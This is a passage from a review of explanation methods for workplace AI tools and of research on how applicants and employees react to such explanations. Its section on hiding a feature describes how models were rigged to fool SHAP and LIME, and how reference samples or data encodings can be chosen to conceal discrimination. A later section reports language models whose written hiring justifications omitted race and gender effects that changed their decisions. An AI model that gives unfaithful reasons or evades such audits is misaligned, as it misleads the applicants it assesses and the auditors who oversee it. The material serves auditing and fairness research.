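Every row is correct. When the employee is compared with a colleague who has only the certificate, the certificate explains none of the difference, because both have it. But a manager who sees "certificate: 0" on a dashboard could easily conclude that the certificate did not matter, although without it the employee would have scored 50 and missed the promotion. SHAP normally uses an average over a sample of people as its reference, so a dashboard that shows SHAP values should state who is in the sample.

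Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each additional input doubles the number of input sets, and 30 inputs produce over a billion. Programs therefore approximate, often by assuming that the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of personnel records. Age, tenure and pay grade tend to rise together, so a calculation that varies them separately includes people who cannot exist, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years' tenure.

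### Local approximation with LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, replaces a complex model with a simple formula that holds only near one case. It works in four steps:

1. Create variants of the employee's record by removing some of her facts.
2. Run the model on each variant and note the score.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is higher the more it resembles the real record.
4. Fit a linear formula with few terms to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

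LIME looks for the formula g that minimises Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where f(z) is the model's score for variant z, π(z) is the variant's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g.

The promotion model allows only four variants, counting the real record. Suppose the real record has a weight of 1, the two variants with one fact removed have 1/2 each, and the variant with neither fact has 1/5. The best-fitting formula is then 35 + 27C + 17T. It gives the employee 79 points instead of 80, and the shares of 27 and 17 add up to 44, although she scores only 40 points more than a colleague with neither fact. If more of the weight goes to the closest variants, the shares approach 30 and 20.

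The choice of weights therefore affects the explanation in a way the recipient cannot notice. Lundberg and Lee showed that one set of weights makes the procedure return the Shapley values, here 25 and 15, whereas LIME's standard weights are a rule of thumb.

With more inputs, LIME cannot try every variant, so it draws a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants, which took under three seconds on a laptop for one fairly large model, and considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, lists sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. An employer can easily check whether sampling affects an explanation by running LIME ten times on the same application. If the top reason changes from run to run, the employer should not send any of these explanations to the applicant.

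A linear formula may also fit badly even near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing users how well the formula fits. According to Fabeyo, however, such approximations can be unreliable for small groups, including applicants with disabilities whose records differ from the majority's, and the usual overall measures of quality do not reveal this unreliability.

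These methods can still be very useful for finding mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of new examples correctly. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred almost only in the atheism examples. A résumé model could similarly learn to recognise a file format that last year's successful applicants used, and its accuracy figure would not reveal the problem.

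### Counterfactual explanations

A program produces a counterfactual by searching for a small change to the input that moves the result across the threshold. In the promotion model, an employee with three years' tenure but no certificate has 50 points, and the certificate would bring her to 80. An employee with the certificate but not the tenure has 60 points, and the tenure would also bring her to 80. An employee with neither would need both to cross the threshold.

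An employee who lacks the certificate can enrol in a course, while one who lacks tenure can only wait, even though she is closer to the pass mark. Developers have to specify which inputs a person can change, because otherwise the search program may include a higher age among its recommended changes.

Counterfactuals are easier to verify than feature attributions because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed record and see whether the result changes. But a true counterfactual may be only one of several, and whoever selects it can choose the least embarrassing one. A counterfactual also holds only for the current model and pass mark. In a ranking, it depends on the other candidates as well, so a certificate that would have put an applicant in the top 20 last month may not be enough next month.

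Haag groups counterfactuals with their logical opposite, anchors, which identify changes that would not alter the decision. For an employee without the certificate, an anchor would be that more tenure alone cannot get her promoted. Employers seldom think to offer this information, but it could save her three years of waiting.

### Lists of criteria and written reasons

The simplest explanation an employer can give is a list of criteria in order of importance. For a points system, the employer can copy the weights. For a complex model, developers can average the size of the feature attributions over many people, but the list then depends on who is included. If everyone in a department holds the certificate, the promotion model ranks them by tenure alone, and a list computed for that department puts tenure first. The list also omits interactions between criteria. "The certificate counts more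 than tenure" is a fair summary of the model, but an employee could not learn from it that she needs both.

Some lists of criteria only repeat what the employer asked the vendor to measure, or what it wrote in the instructions to a language model, and are not derived from the model itself. They describe what the employer intended, and only a test can show whether the model's outputs match that intention.

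Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an explanation in ordinary prose. An employer can instruct them to give reasons before the decision, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, or after it. Only reasons given before the decision can affect it, because the model generates text piece by piece and each new piece depends on the text before it. In both cases, the explanation is another output of the same model, not a record of its computation, and can be wrong in the same ways as its other outputs.

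*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) observes that readable reasoning makes language models seem exceptionally suited to screening résumés. Readable reasoning does not show that a model identifies the better candidate, or that the reasons it gives are the real ones.

The format of the output determines how much a recruiter can check. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a plain pass or fail. A recruiter can check the most with a rubric, in which the model assesses each required qualification separately, because each entry can be compared with the résumé. When the models had to choose between two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly affected the choice. A justification that only listed the winner's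 qualifications would omit the effect of the order.

### Hiding a feature from SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME can fail by accident, but a company can also make them fail on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used datasets on criminal defendants, local crime rates and loan applicants to build models that decided by race or gender alone. They added a detector to each model to recognise the artificial variants that SHAP and LIME generate. The combined model applied the discriminatory rule to real records and a harmless rule to the variants. The detector works because the variants often don't resemble any real record. For example, a variant of a personnel file might combine ten years' tenure with a starting date last spring.

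LIME then ranked a harmless feature as the most important one for every test case in two of the datasets and for 91% in the other. The attack was less effective against SHAP, working in 84% to 100% of cases with one harmless feature as a decoy and in about 70% with two. The models that deceived SHAP also agreed with the original discriminatory rule in only 75% to 91% of cases, while those that deceived LIME agreed with it every time.

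Researchers have since developed defences. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a method that detects anomalies in how a model treats the variants. The method mitigated the attack on several datasets. *SHLIME* (2025) is another attempt to foil such attacks. These defences address rigged models, but someone can also hide a feature without changing the model.

One way to hide a feature's influence is through the choice of reference group. The certificate's share fell from 25 to 0 when the comparison was with someone who also had it. In the same way, a woman's gender gets a share of zero if the reference group consists only of women, however many points the model deducts for it. An all-female group would be conspicuous, but a slightly skewed sample would go unnoticed. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues,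 2025) describes an earlier attack that samples the reference data in this way.

Hwang and colleagues changed even less. They altered only how the data given to SHAP represented age and race, for instance by sorting ages into ranges, which analysts do routinely. In census data on income, this moved age from the most important feature to the fifth most important for one person, although the model was the same. In health insurance data, putting Black and White people into a single category reduced the apparent importance of race almost to zero.

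The altered explanations passed a common quality check, as their shares still added up to the model's original prediction for at least 88% of people in the age tests and at least 98% in the race tests. The check is weak because incorrect shares can also add up to the right total. In the promotion example, shares of 5 for the certificate and 35 for tenure would also add up to 40.

Researchers call the use of innocent-looking explanations for an unfair model "fairwashing". *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), an overview of the field, reports a proof that fairwashing is possible even when all predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations without inspecting the model. According to the overview, such audits can still be useful, but what they can guarantee is limited.

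The experiments show that an explanation from a company suspected of discrimination is poor evidence that it did not discriminate. An auditor needs to examine how the company prepared its data, as Hwang and colleagues recommend, and compare results by group. The experiments do not show that employers or vendors mislead people this way in practice. They used data on crime, credit, income and insurance, and the deception was deliberate.

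### Reasons that language models leave out

Language models can treat candidates differently by race and gender without anyone deliberately manipulating them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models identical résumés under names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In a simple test setting, this instruction nearly eliminated the differences in interview rates. Differences of up to 12 percentage points returned when the prompt contained realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These differences consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

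The researchers then searched the written justifications of three commercial models for race and gender, using keywords and another language model, and found no mention of either. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason before answering. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and they found no acknowledgement of the signal in its reasoning for any of them. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. But chance would not explain a pattern in favour of one group, and the groups' interview rates differed by 10 to 11 percentage points.

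Karvonen and Marks provide more direct evidence that such information drives decisions. In four models whose internals are open to researchers, they located the activity patterns corresponding to race and gender and shifted them to a neutral midpoint, which typically reduced the differences to below one percentage point. An employer that rents a model through a vendor usually cannot do this and has only the text the model produces.

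Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance which attributes to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for relevant attributes in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model proposes attributes that might matter and writes pairs of résumés that differ in only one of them. The model under test decides on both résumés. If its decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain, another language model checks whether the tested model's reasoning cited the attribute. The researchers count a preference as unstated if the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the pairs in which the two résumés received different decisions.

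Of the seven models tested on 1,336 hiring cases, five had an unstated preference for women and five for candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly of about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, favored Spanish speakers for a software job whose description did not mention languages, a preference people would probably not have thought to test for.

The hiring test used only one job description, and the model that wrote the résumé pairs may have changed more than it should have. The 95% confidence interval includes zero for about a third of the preferences found across hiring, loans and university admissions. Arcuschin and colleagues also stress that an unstated factor is not necessarily discriminatory, because it may be a legitimate criterion.

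Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. However, a response can mention an attribute without reporting its effect. In the loan test, Grok's reasoning sometimes included an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant, which the method also counts as a mention. Training a model to reason does not seem to solve the problem either, since QwQ-32B had as many unstated preferences on loan applications as a related model without such training.

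All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Roy and colleagues tested newer ones in 2026 and found little or no difference by name, so current screening tools may not all favour the same groups. The finding that a fluent and sensible justification can omit something that changed the decision should still apply to newer models. Roy and colleagues also point out that agreement between a model's decision, its stated reasons and the résumé does not establish that the reasons reflect the model's internal computation.

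Asking the model what would have changed its decision does not help much. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayne and others in which language models could not reliably produce minimal counterfactuals because they changed too much or too little. A more dependable method is to change the résumé and run the model again, several times if its outputs vary.

### Does a readable model predict less well?

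If explanations of complex models are this fragile, employers could instead use models that people can read. The standard objection is that such models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Fabeyo likewise reports that decision trees tend to predict less well than neural networks, especially with very many variables, as is typical in hiring.

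The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of this view. In a 2019 article, which Slack and colleagues summarise, she argued that post hoc explanations are unreliable because they may not be faithful to the model, and that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. She also disputes that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She holds that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on tabular data, with one row per person and a meaningful column for each fact, if analysts prepare the columns carefully.

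The promotion model shows how this is possible. The points system that fits it best starts at 37.5 and adds 25 points for the certificate and 15 for tenure. Because it ignores the interaction, it is wrong by 2.5 points for every employee, but it still puts the same people above and below the pass mark of 70. In a real workforce, some people would score within 2.5 points of the pass mark, and the error could change the decision about them.

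*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* points out that hiring has no established correct answers, so researchers often measure accuracy by agreement with human ratings or past hiring decisions. A complex model that scores two points higher than a simple one on such a measure may only be better at reproducing those ratings or decisions.

Rudin's position is therefore more convincing for records such as tenure, certificates, attendance and sales. An employer that wants a complex model for these should first fit a simple one and compare the two on people whose records neither model has processed. For free text the trade-off is real, because no short points system can interpret the wording of a CV. In that case, a language model can mark each qualification as present or absent, and a published rule can combine the results into a score. The first step remains opaque, but a recruiter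 can check each result against the CV.

A readable model can still be unfair. The tenure rule does not mention gender, but it may hold back women more often than men if the company does not count parental leave toward tenure. Only a comparison of promotion rates would reveal this effect.

### When people accept an unfaithful explanation

Suppose the promotion model also deducts 20 points from women and the explanation omits this. A woman with only tenure scores 30. The company tells her clearly that she lacks the certificate. She finds this reasonable and takes an evening course for a year. She then scores 60, but a man with the same record scores 80 and gets the promotion.

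If the company had surveyed her after the first rejection, she might have said that she understood and accepted the decision. Her acceptance would have been genuine but based on a false account, and she would have lost a year and the chance to contest the deduction. The company is also worse off, because a convincing explanation makes complaints less likely, and complaints are one of the few ways it could learn that its model is faulty.

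*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which people acting as hiring managers agreed with an AI more often when they saw its reasoning, even though they knew it lacked an important fact about the candidates. If the reasoning is also unfaithful, a manager who passes it on to an employee unknowingly gives a false reason for the decision.

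Human managers also give reasons that sound better than the real ones, sometimes without realising it. But an employer can rerun a model's decision with a different name on the file, often with little effort, which is impossible with a manager's decision. An employer that has not run this test does not know whether its explanations of the model's decisions are true, however well its staff receive them.

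## Why explanations are expected to raise acceptance

The accuracy of an explanation does not determine whether it angers or satisfies the person who receives it. Predicting the reaction requires a theory of why people accept decisions. Psychologists have developed several, mostly for decisions by human managers, judges and test administrators. People who argue for explaining AI tools draw on these theories, but often leave out the conditions attached to them.

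### Explanations as evidence of a fair procedure

The most developed argument comes from research on organisational justice, which studies what people at work regard as fair. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), a statistical summary of 183 studies, distinguishes four aspects that people judge: the result (distributive justice), the procedure (procedural justice), the politeness and respect they receive (interpersonal justice), and the explanations for the procedure or the result (informational justice).

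In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules for a fair procedure. It should treat everyone consistently, be free from bias, use accurate information, allow mistakes to be corrected, meet ethical standards, and consider the views of the groups it affects.

The argument for explanations is based on the premise that people accept a bad result more readily if they think the procedure was fair. They judge the procedure by rules like Leventhal's, but an applicant who was rejected because a model ranked her 40th cannot see whether the model followed them. If it did, an explanation can show her this, which should make her more willing to accept the rejection.

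This conclusion holds only if the model followed the rules. According to Jerald Greenberg's account, as summarised by Colquitt and colleagues, explanations work by giving people the information they need to evaluate a procedure, and that evaluation can be negative. If the applicant learns that the model misread her three-year job as a three-month job, she knows that it broke the accuracy rule. The theory therefore predicts that explaining a bad procedure lowers acceptance. Greenberg's concept covers truthfulness as well as justification, according to the overview *Organizational Justice*, although recipients can usually judge only whether an explanation seems truthful.

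Gilliland (1992) applied these ideas to hiring in the dissertation *The Perceived Fairness of Selection Systems* and listed 13 procedural rules, which Gilliland (1993) reduced to ten in an article of the same title. The 13 rules include informative feedback, information on how the employer scores a test, and evidence that the test predicts job performance. Such evidence might help most with tests that do not look relevant to the job, which would include the online games that some employers use for screening. More information on how decisions are made should make the process seem fairer, but Gilliland (1992) adds in passing the crucial condition "providing they are made fairly". In the dissertation's experiment with 260 students, the job-relatedness of the test affected perceived fairness, while an explanation of why the test was suitable had no comparable effect.

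Explanations should also matter most to people who were unsuccessful. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue in *An integrative framework* that the effect of a fair procedure depends on the result. People who get what they want have little reason to examine how the decision was made.

According to fairness theory, which Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano introduced in 1998, people resent a decision when they can easily imagine a better outcome. Telling rejected applicants that the successful candidate was more qualified makes a better outcome harder to imagine. A counterfactual explanation, which tells them what would have changed the decision, makes it easier. It may therefore be the most useful explanation for their next application but also the most painful to read.

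A convincing explanation may also make rejected applicants think worse of themselves, even if it improves their opinion of the employer. According to *High procedural fairness* (2002), a fair procedure strengthens the effect of the result on people's self-esteem, because they attribute the result to themselves. The review *Procedural Justice* covers other research that questions whether fair procedures are always beneficial.

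### Explanations as grounds for trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects it to do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. Trust depends on three perceived qualities of the other party: ability (competence in the matter at hand), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable).

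An explanation can provide evidence of ability, benevolence and integrity. However, applicants know little about an employer's benevolence, and Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship. Explaining the criteria might therefore affect applicants' trust mainly by showing what principles the employer follows. If applicants find those principles unacceptable, being honest about them will not increase trust. Making a system predictable is not enough either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news. Employees can predict his reaction, so they do not risk bringing him any.

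Their model concerns trust in people. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See extended it to machines and replaced the three qualities with performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They expect operators to trust a system if they can understand its algorithms and if these seem capable of achieving the operators' goals. Understanding alone is not enough, because a recruiter who discovers that a model mostly counts keywords has good reason to trust it less.

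Explanations can sometimes preserve trust in an imperfect system. Lee and See cite studies in which a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one, and in which people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. By this logic, a manager might keep using a shift planner that always underestimates the Christmas rush if someone has told her about the error.

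The theory fits the people who use a tool better than the people it assesses. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals. A tool that screens thousands of applications is meant to help recruiters find good hires, mainly by rejecting applicants. An applicant may come to regard the tool as fair, but she has little reason to expect it to help her get the job.

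### Explanations as a remedy for reluctance

According to technology acceptance models, the best known of which Fred Davis published in 1989, people intend to use a tool if they expect it to be useful and easy to use. An explanation could show a manager what a shift-planning tool is good at and how to work with it. *Spare me the details* (Langer, Baum and colleagues, 2021) cites this research in support of the common view that additional information increases acceptance. But the models describe people who operate a tool, and an explanation that takes ten minutes to read makes the tool harder to use.

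Algorithm aversion, a general preference for human decisions over those of algorithms, is a more specific obstacle. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), a study from the University of Graz, attributes it partly to opacity. An explanation should help if people dislike AI decisions because they cannot understand them. But the study also lists causes that an explanation does not remove. Applicants want a human involved, believe that AI lacks intuition, and doubt that it can recognise what is unique about them. An explanation that lists experience, certificates and languages confirms that the software ignored everything else. The Graz researchers therefore expected explanations to help less when an AI makes the decision than when a human does.

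Aversion may also depend on the task. Pomrehn and Wehner's *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management* builds on research by Min Kyung Lee, which found that people considered algorithms about as fair as humans at mechanical tasks such as assigning work, but less fair at evaluating performance. Explanations would then have little aversion to overcome in shift planning and much more in appraisals. This seems plausible for a simple division of tasks, but a parent scheduled to work despite having a sick child may not see shift planning as mechanical.

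### How an explanation can lower acceptance

Markus Langer and colleagues distinguish between telling applicants what a procedure does (process information) and telling them why it is a good one (justification). In an automated interview, process information might be that the software analyses what applicants say and how they say it. A justification would be that the interview is designed to predict job performance.

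Information about the process gives applicants more to object to. If an employer says only that a program can infer personality, applicants may not question the claim, but they may well do so if they learn that the program uses their voice. Applicants also judge fairness by whether a procedure meets their expectations, and they may expect a reason for the method but not technical details. If this is right, it is hard for an explanation to both inform and reassure applicants, because the message most likely to reassure them tells them least about their own assessment.

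Even an accurate and lawful criterion can offend employees. Someone who has calmed angry customers for years may learn that her rating depends only on the length of her calls and the number of cases she closes. *Rejected by an AI?* cites a 2020 study by Newman and others for the concern that algorithms reduce people to quantifiable performance data. A fuller explanation would make this concern worse.

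Pomrehn and Wehner describe a "transparency paradox", in which information helps up to a point and then causes confusion. Details can also make people feel watched. For example, employees who learn that a system records their speech rate and eye movements may worry more about their privacy and feel less able to show what they can do. The paradox is hard to test because almost any result fits it unless researchers specify in advance where the turning point lies.

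An explanation can also lower acceptance if it makes a test easier to fake. Ease of faking is one of Gilliland's 13 rules, so honest applicants could see the procedure as less fair, even though the explanation makes the scoring clearer.

### Reasons without content

The theories above mostly assume that people take in the content of an explanation. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, argued that people often respond only to its form. (This is the psychologist Ellen Langer, who has no connection with *Spare me the details*.)

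Experimenters approached 120 people at a university photocopier in New York and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The paper called the empty reason "placebic" information, the origin of the term "placebic explanation". A favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large otherwise.

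| Share of people who agreed | Request only | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Ellen Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason. When the favour is larger, they consider the reason itself, and an empty one no longer persuades them.

Popular accounts tend to omit the large favours. The evidence for the small ones is also thin, because the rise from 60% to 93% was a rise from 9 of 15 people to 14 of 15. In the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that the empty reason increased agreement by 12.5 percentage points across all requests, with a standard error of 11, so chance could easily account for the difference. Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984),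 a partial replication with different wording, did not reproduce the effect. People in her experiments agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they evidently considered what the reason said. The original researchers replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

If the effect exists, it should be strongest among people who use the tool. A recruiter on her eightieth application can accept a recommendation with one click, and a sentence that merely sounds like a reason may be enough to make her do so. A rejected applicant has far more at stake and is likely to read the explanation more critically. But contesting a rejection takes effort and accepting it does not, so the photocopier study does not clearly predict how applicants will react.

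### Effort and fit

A recruiter who reads every explanation carefully has less time for the CVs. She saves time only if checking the explanation is quicker than assessing the applicant herself. Lee and See therefore advise matching the amount of information to the time available for the decision.

The form of an explanation matters as much as the amount of information in it. Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to explain why graphs worked better than tables in some experiments and worse in others. According to the theory, a display helps if it matches the task. People see a trend more easily in a graph and find an exact value more easily in a table. If the display doesn't match, they have to translate it first, which takes effort and leads to mistakes.

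For personnel tools, the theory predicts no general benefit from explanations. Feature attributions may suit a recruiter who wonders why a strong applicant scored low. They are less suitable for choosing between two finalists, particularly if the program compares each with a different reference group. A manager who wants to swap two Saturday shifts needs to know which rule the swap would break, and gains little from a chart of how much weight the planner gives to seniority.

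### Knowing the reason and changing the result

None of Leventhal's six rules requires an explanation, but two of them give people some influence by allowing mistakes to be corrected and their views to be heard. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, whose 1975 research on legal disputes founded the study of procedural justice, also focused on control. They distinguished control over the process, such as having enough time to present one's case, from control over the decision. People were willing to leave the decision to someone else as long as they kept control over the process. Colquitt and colleagues call this one of the most replicated findings in the field.

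An explanation by itself provides neither kind of control, and it can make the lack of control more obvious. The applicant whose three-year job was recorded as three months may be angrier once she knows about the mistake if nobody will correct it. If control matters more than reasons, an employer would gain more acceptance by letting staff comment on a draft roster than by explaining the final one. Control and explanations also work together, because people need to know the reasons before they can make their case.

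If people are content as long as they can present their case, as the finding about process control suggests, an employer might satisfy them with a comment box that nobody reads.

### Is acceptance the right aim?

Employers have their own reasons to want acceptance. Markus Langer and colleagues point out that applicants who dislike an automated procedure may withdraw, which leaves fewer suitable candidates. Pomrehn and Wehner expect that employees who react badly to algorithmic management will think more about leaving. According to Gilliland, rejected applicants may stop buying the company's products, and perceived fairness may influence whether they and their lawyers bring a discrimination case.

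If a reassuring letter dissuades an applicant from suing, the company saves money whether or not it discriminated against her. Researchers on organisational justice count a procedure as just if most people perceive it that way, so their findings alone cannot show whether the company discriminated.

Acceptance still has value. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. Gilliland argues that employers have an ethical duty to consider how selection affects applicants' well-being. A considerate explanation is kinder than silence, even if the result is the same. But more acceptance is good only if the tool warrants it. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They describe a cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for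 24 hours until it ran aground.

The same principle can apply to the people being assessed, who should accept sound decisions and contest unsound ones. Suppose an employer rejects 100 applicants, 80 correctly and 20 by mistake, and half of each group accept the result. An explanation that only reassures might raise acceptance to 60% in both groups. Then 60 applicants would accept the result instead of 50, but applicants would contest only 8 of the 20 mistakes instead of 10. An informative explanation might raise acceptance to 60% among those rejected correctly and lower it to 30% among those rejected by mistake. Then 54 applicants would accept the result, and applicants would contest 14 of the mistakes. An employer that surveys only satisfaction would choose the reassuring explanation because more applicants accept the result.

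### Rival predictions

The theories disagree on several points that evidence can decide:

1. If opacity is the main cause of algorithm aversion, explaining an AI's decision should make it nearly as acceptable as a human's. If people mainly doubt that software can judge them, most of the gap should remain.
2. If more information means more perceived fairness, details of the scoring should help applicants accept it. If details invite doubt, a short justification should work better.
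3. If people respond to content, an empty reason should do no better than none. If they respond to form, it should do as well as a real one, at least in routine decisions.
4. If explanations help people evaluate a tool, they should raise acceptance of good tools and lower acceptance of bad ones. If they mainly persuade, acceptance should rise for both.
5. If people want to understand a decision, reasons should help even when they cannot change it. If they want influence, a chance to comment or appeal should help more.
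6. If explanations are useful in general, recruiters and managers should make better decisions with almost any of them. If fit matters, only explanations that suit the task and are quick to check should improve decisions.

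## Experiments with applicants and employees who are assessed

An explanation can raise people's trust in a selection procedure when they imagine applying but have no effect when they really apply. *People's reactions to decisions by human vs. algorithmic decision-makers* (Sonderegger, Wesche and colleagues, 2022) reports both results from experiments with similar designs. In the first, 270 people read about a hypothetical selection decision by a human or an algorithm, and some also read an explanation of the decision process. Those who read the explanation reported more trust and acceptance and found the process more transparent. In the second, 183 people competed in a real qualifying session for a well-paid product test, and the explanation had no effect. The researchers preregistered the second experiment, which limits their freedom to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

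### Imagined and real applications

People who read a hypothetical scenario have little to judge a procedure by, so a few sentences of explanation make up much of what they know about it. The same sentences add little for someone who has just taken a test, because she already knows whether it seemed sensible and how well she did, and she wants the prize. Participants in a scenario may also guess that the explanation is supposed to help, and answer accordingly.

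The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose explanations raise trust by 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, whether or not anything is at stake. With equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, an experiment with 270 people would detect this effect about 70% of the time, but one with 183 people only about half the time. The two results alone do not establish that the effect of explanations on trust depends on the stakes.

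Two larger experiments make it more plausible. Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, invited 801 people in the UK to apply for a pool of participants in future market studies. The applicants were recruited on Prolific, a platform whose members often earn their main income from paid surveys, so a place in the pool was worth having. The company and its algorithm were fictitious, and the researchers accepted or rejected people at random. Some applicants read a short explanation that the algorithm would review their demographic details and mindset and use data on earlier successful applicants to assess their fit.

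The table shows the effects in points on a seven-point scale, calculated from the paper's regression models for applicants who believed that an algorithm had assessed them.

| Aspect of fairness | Explanation, rejected applicants | Explanation, accepted applicants | Acceptance instead of rejection, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | +0.21 | −0.02 | +1.37 |
| Result | +0.04 | −0.14 | +3.09 |
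| Respectful treatment | +0.24 | −0.04 | +1.28 |
| Information received | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.97 |

The explanation reliably changed only the last row. Applicants felt better informed but did not consider the procedure or the result fairer. In the paper's model of satisfaction, each extra point for information is associated with only 0.19 points more satisfaction with the decision-maker, so the explanation would raise satisfaction by about 0.1 point.

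Even this small gain is a little troubling, because the false explanation made people feel better informed about an algorithm that had assessed nobody. Some applicants dealt with a version of the algorithm called Emily, which had a woman's face, used emojis and made typos. Emily told rejected applicants nothing about the decision, yet raised their rating for respectful treatment by 0.84 points, more than the explanation raised any rating.

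Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, measured a choice instead of an opinion. In their online experiment, 744 people in the United States solved puzzles, counted zeros in a grid, and then performed a "job" that combined both tasks. Each of them chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide between them and another worker, and earned 50 pence if hired. In the baseline group, 46.7% chose the algorithm. Another group first saw the algorithm's complete formula:

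Predicted job score = 0.33 × first test + 0.39 × second test − 0.35 (if male) + 2.6

In this group, 50.6% chose the algorithm. The difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +13 points. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. Men also learned from the formula that the algorithm deducted points for their gender, so opposite reactions from men and women may have partly cancelled out.

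The formula is about as faithful and complete as an explanation can be. The algorithm also picked the stronger worker in 67% of pairs, compared with 56% for the managers, but the workers did not know this when they chose. If people avoided algorithms mainly because they are opaque, showing them the formula should have made a bigger difference.

However, all of these experiments explained the procedure or the criteria, and none told applicants why they in particular had failed. People may still value a reason for their own result when real money or a real job is at stake. *Rejected by an AI?* describes a 2001 study by Gilliland and others, which included scenarios and a field experiment and found that, overall, reasons in rejection letters made human hiring decisions seem fairer. The experiments on AI mostly test individual reasons in scenarios and general explanations under real or apparent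 stakes, so it is hard to tell whether the type of explanation or the stakes make the difference.

### Knowing only that AI decides

Several laws require little more than a notice that the employer uses AI. Most experiments study the effect of such a notice by telling some people that an algorithm made the decision and others that a human did.

The results conflict. In both of their experiments, including the one with real incentives, Sonderegger and colleagues found that people trusted and accepted the human more. *Fairness perceptions of algorithm-driven hiring procedures* reports that people considered hiring by algorithm less fair, and links this to the belief that an algorithm cannot recognise what is unique about a candidate. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024) summarises an experiment by Bankins and others on six personnel functions, in which people trusted human decisions more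 and found them more respectful.

In the experiment by Ochmann and colleagues, by contrast, whether applicants thought a human or an algorithm had assessed them made no significant difference to any aspect of fairness. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025) describes an experiment by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler in which nearly 250 people completed an online application exercise and learned whether they had got the role. Their perceptions of fairness also did not seem to vary with whether the decision came from a hiring manager, an algorithm, or a manager using an algorithm.

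The task may explain some of the conflict. Few people would expect a human to read applications for a survey pool, but many would for a senior management job. The stakes do not explain it, since Sonderegger and colleagues found a preference for humans when the incentives were real, while Ochmann and colleagues found no such preference among people who believed they were applying.

None of these comparisons between human and AI assessment quite matches the effect of a legal notice, which informs an applicant about an algorithm that would have assessed her anyway. If she had assumed that a recruiter would read her CV, her reaction may resemble the difference between the human and AI conditions. If she already expected software, as many applicants now do, she learns nothing new from the notice. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the reactions of applicants who expect a human than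 of those who expect software, and applicants who expect a human are becoming rarer.

### What the system analyses, and why

Telling people what a system measures can make their reactions worse. Markus Langer and colleagues tested this with 124 German students who imagined they had applied for a job. They read a description of an automated interview and then watched a video in which a virtual interviewer questioned an applicant, detected that she was nervous and tried to calm her.

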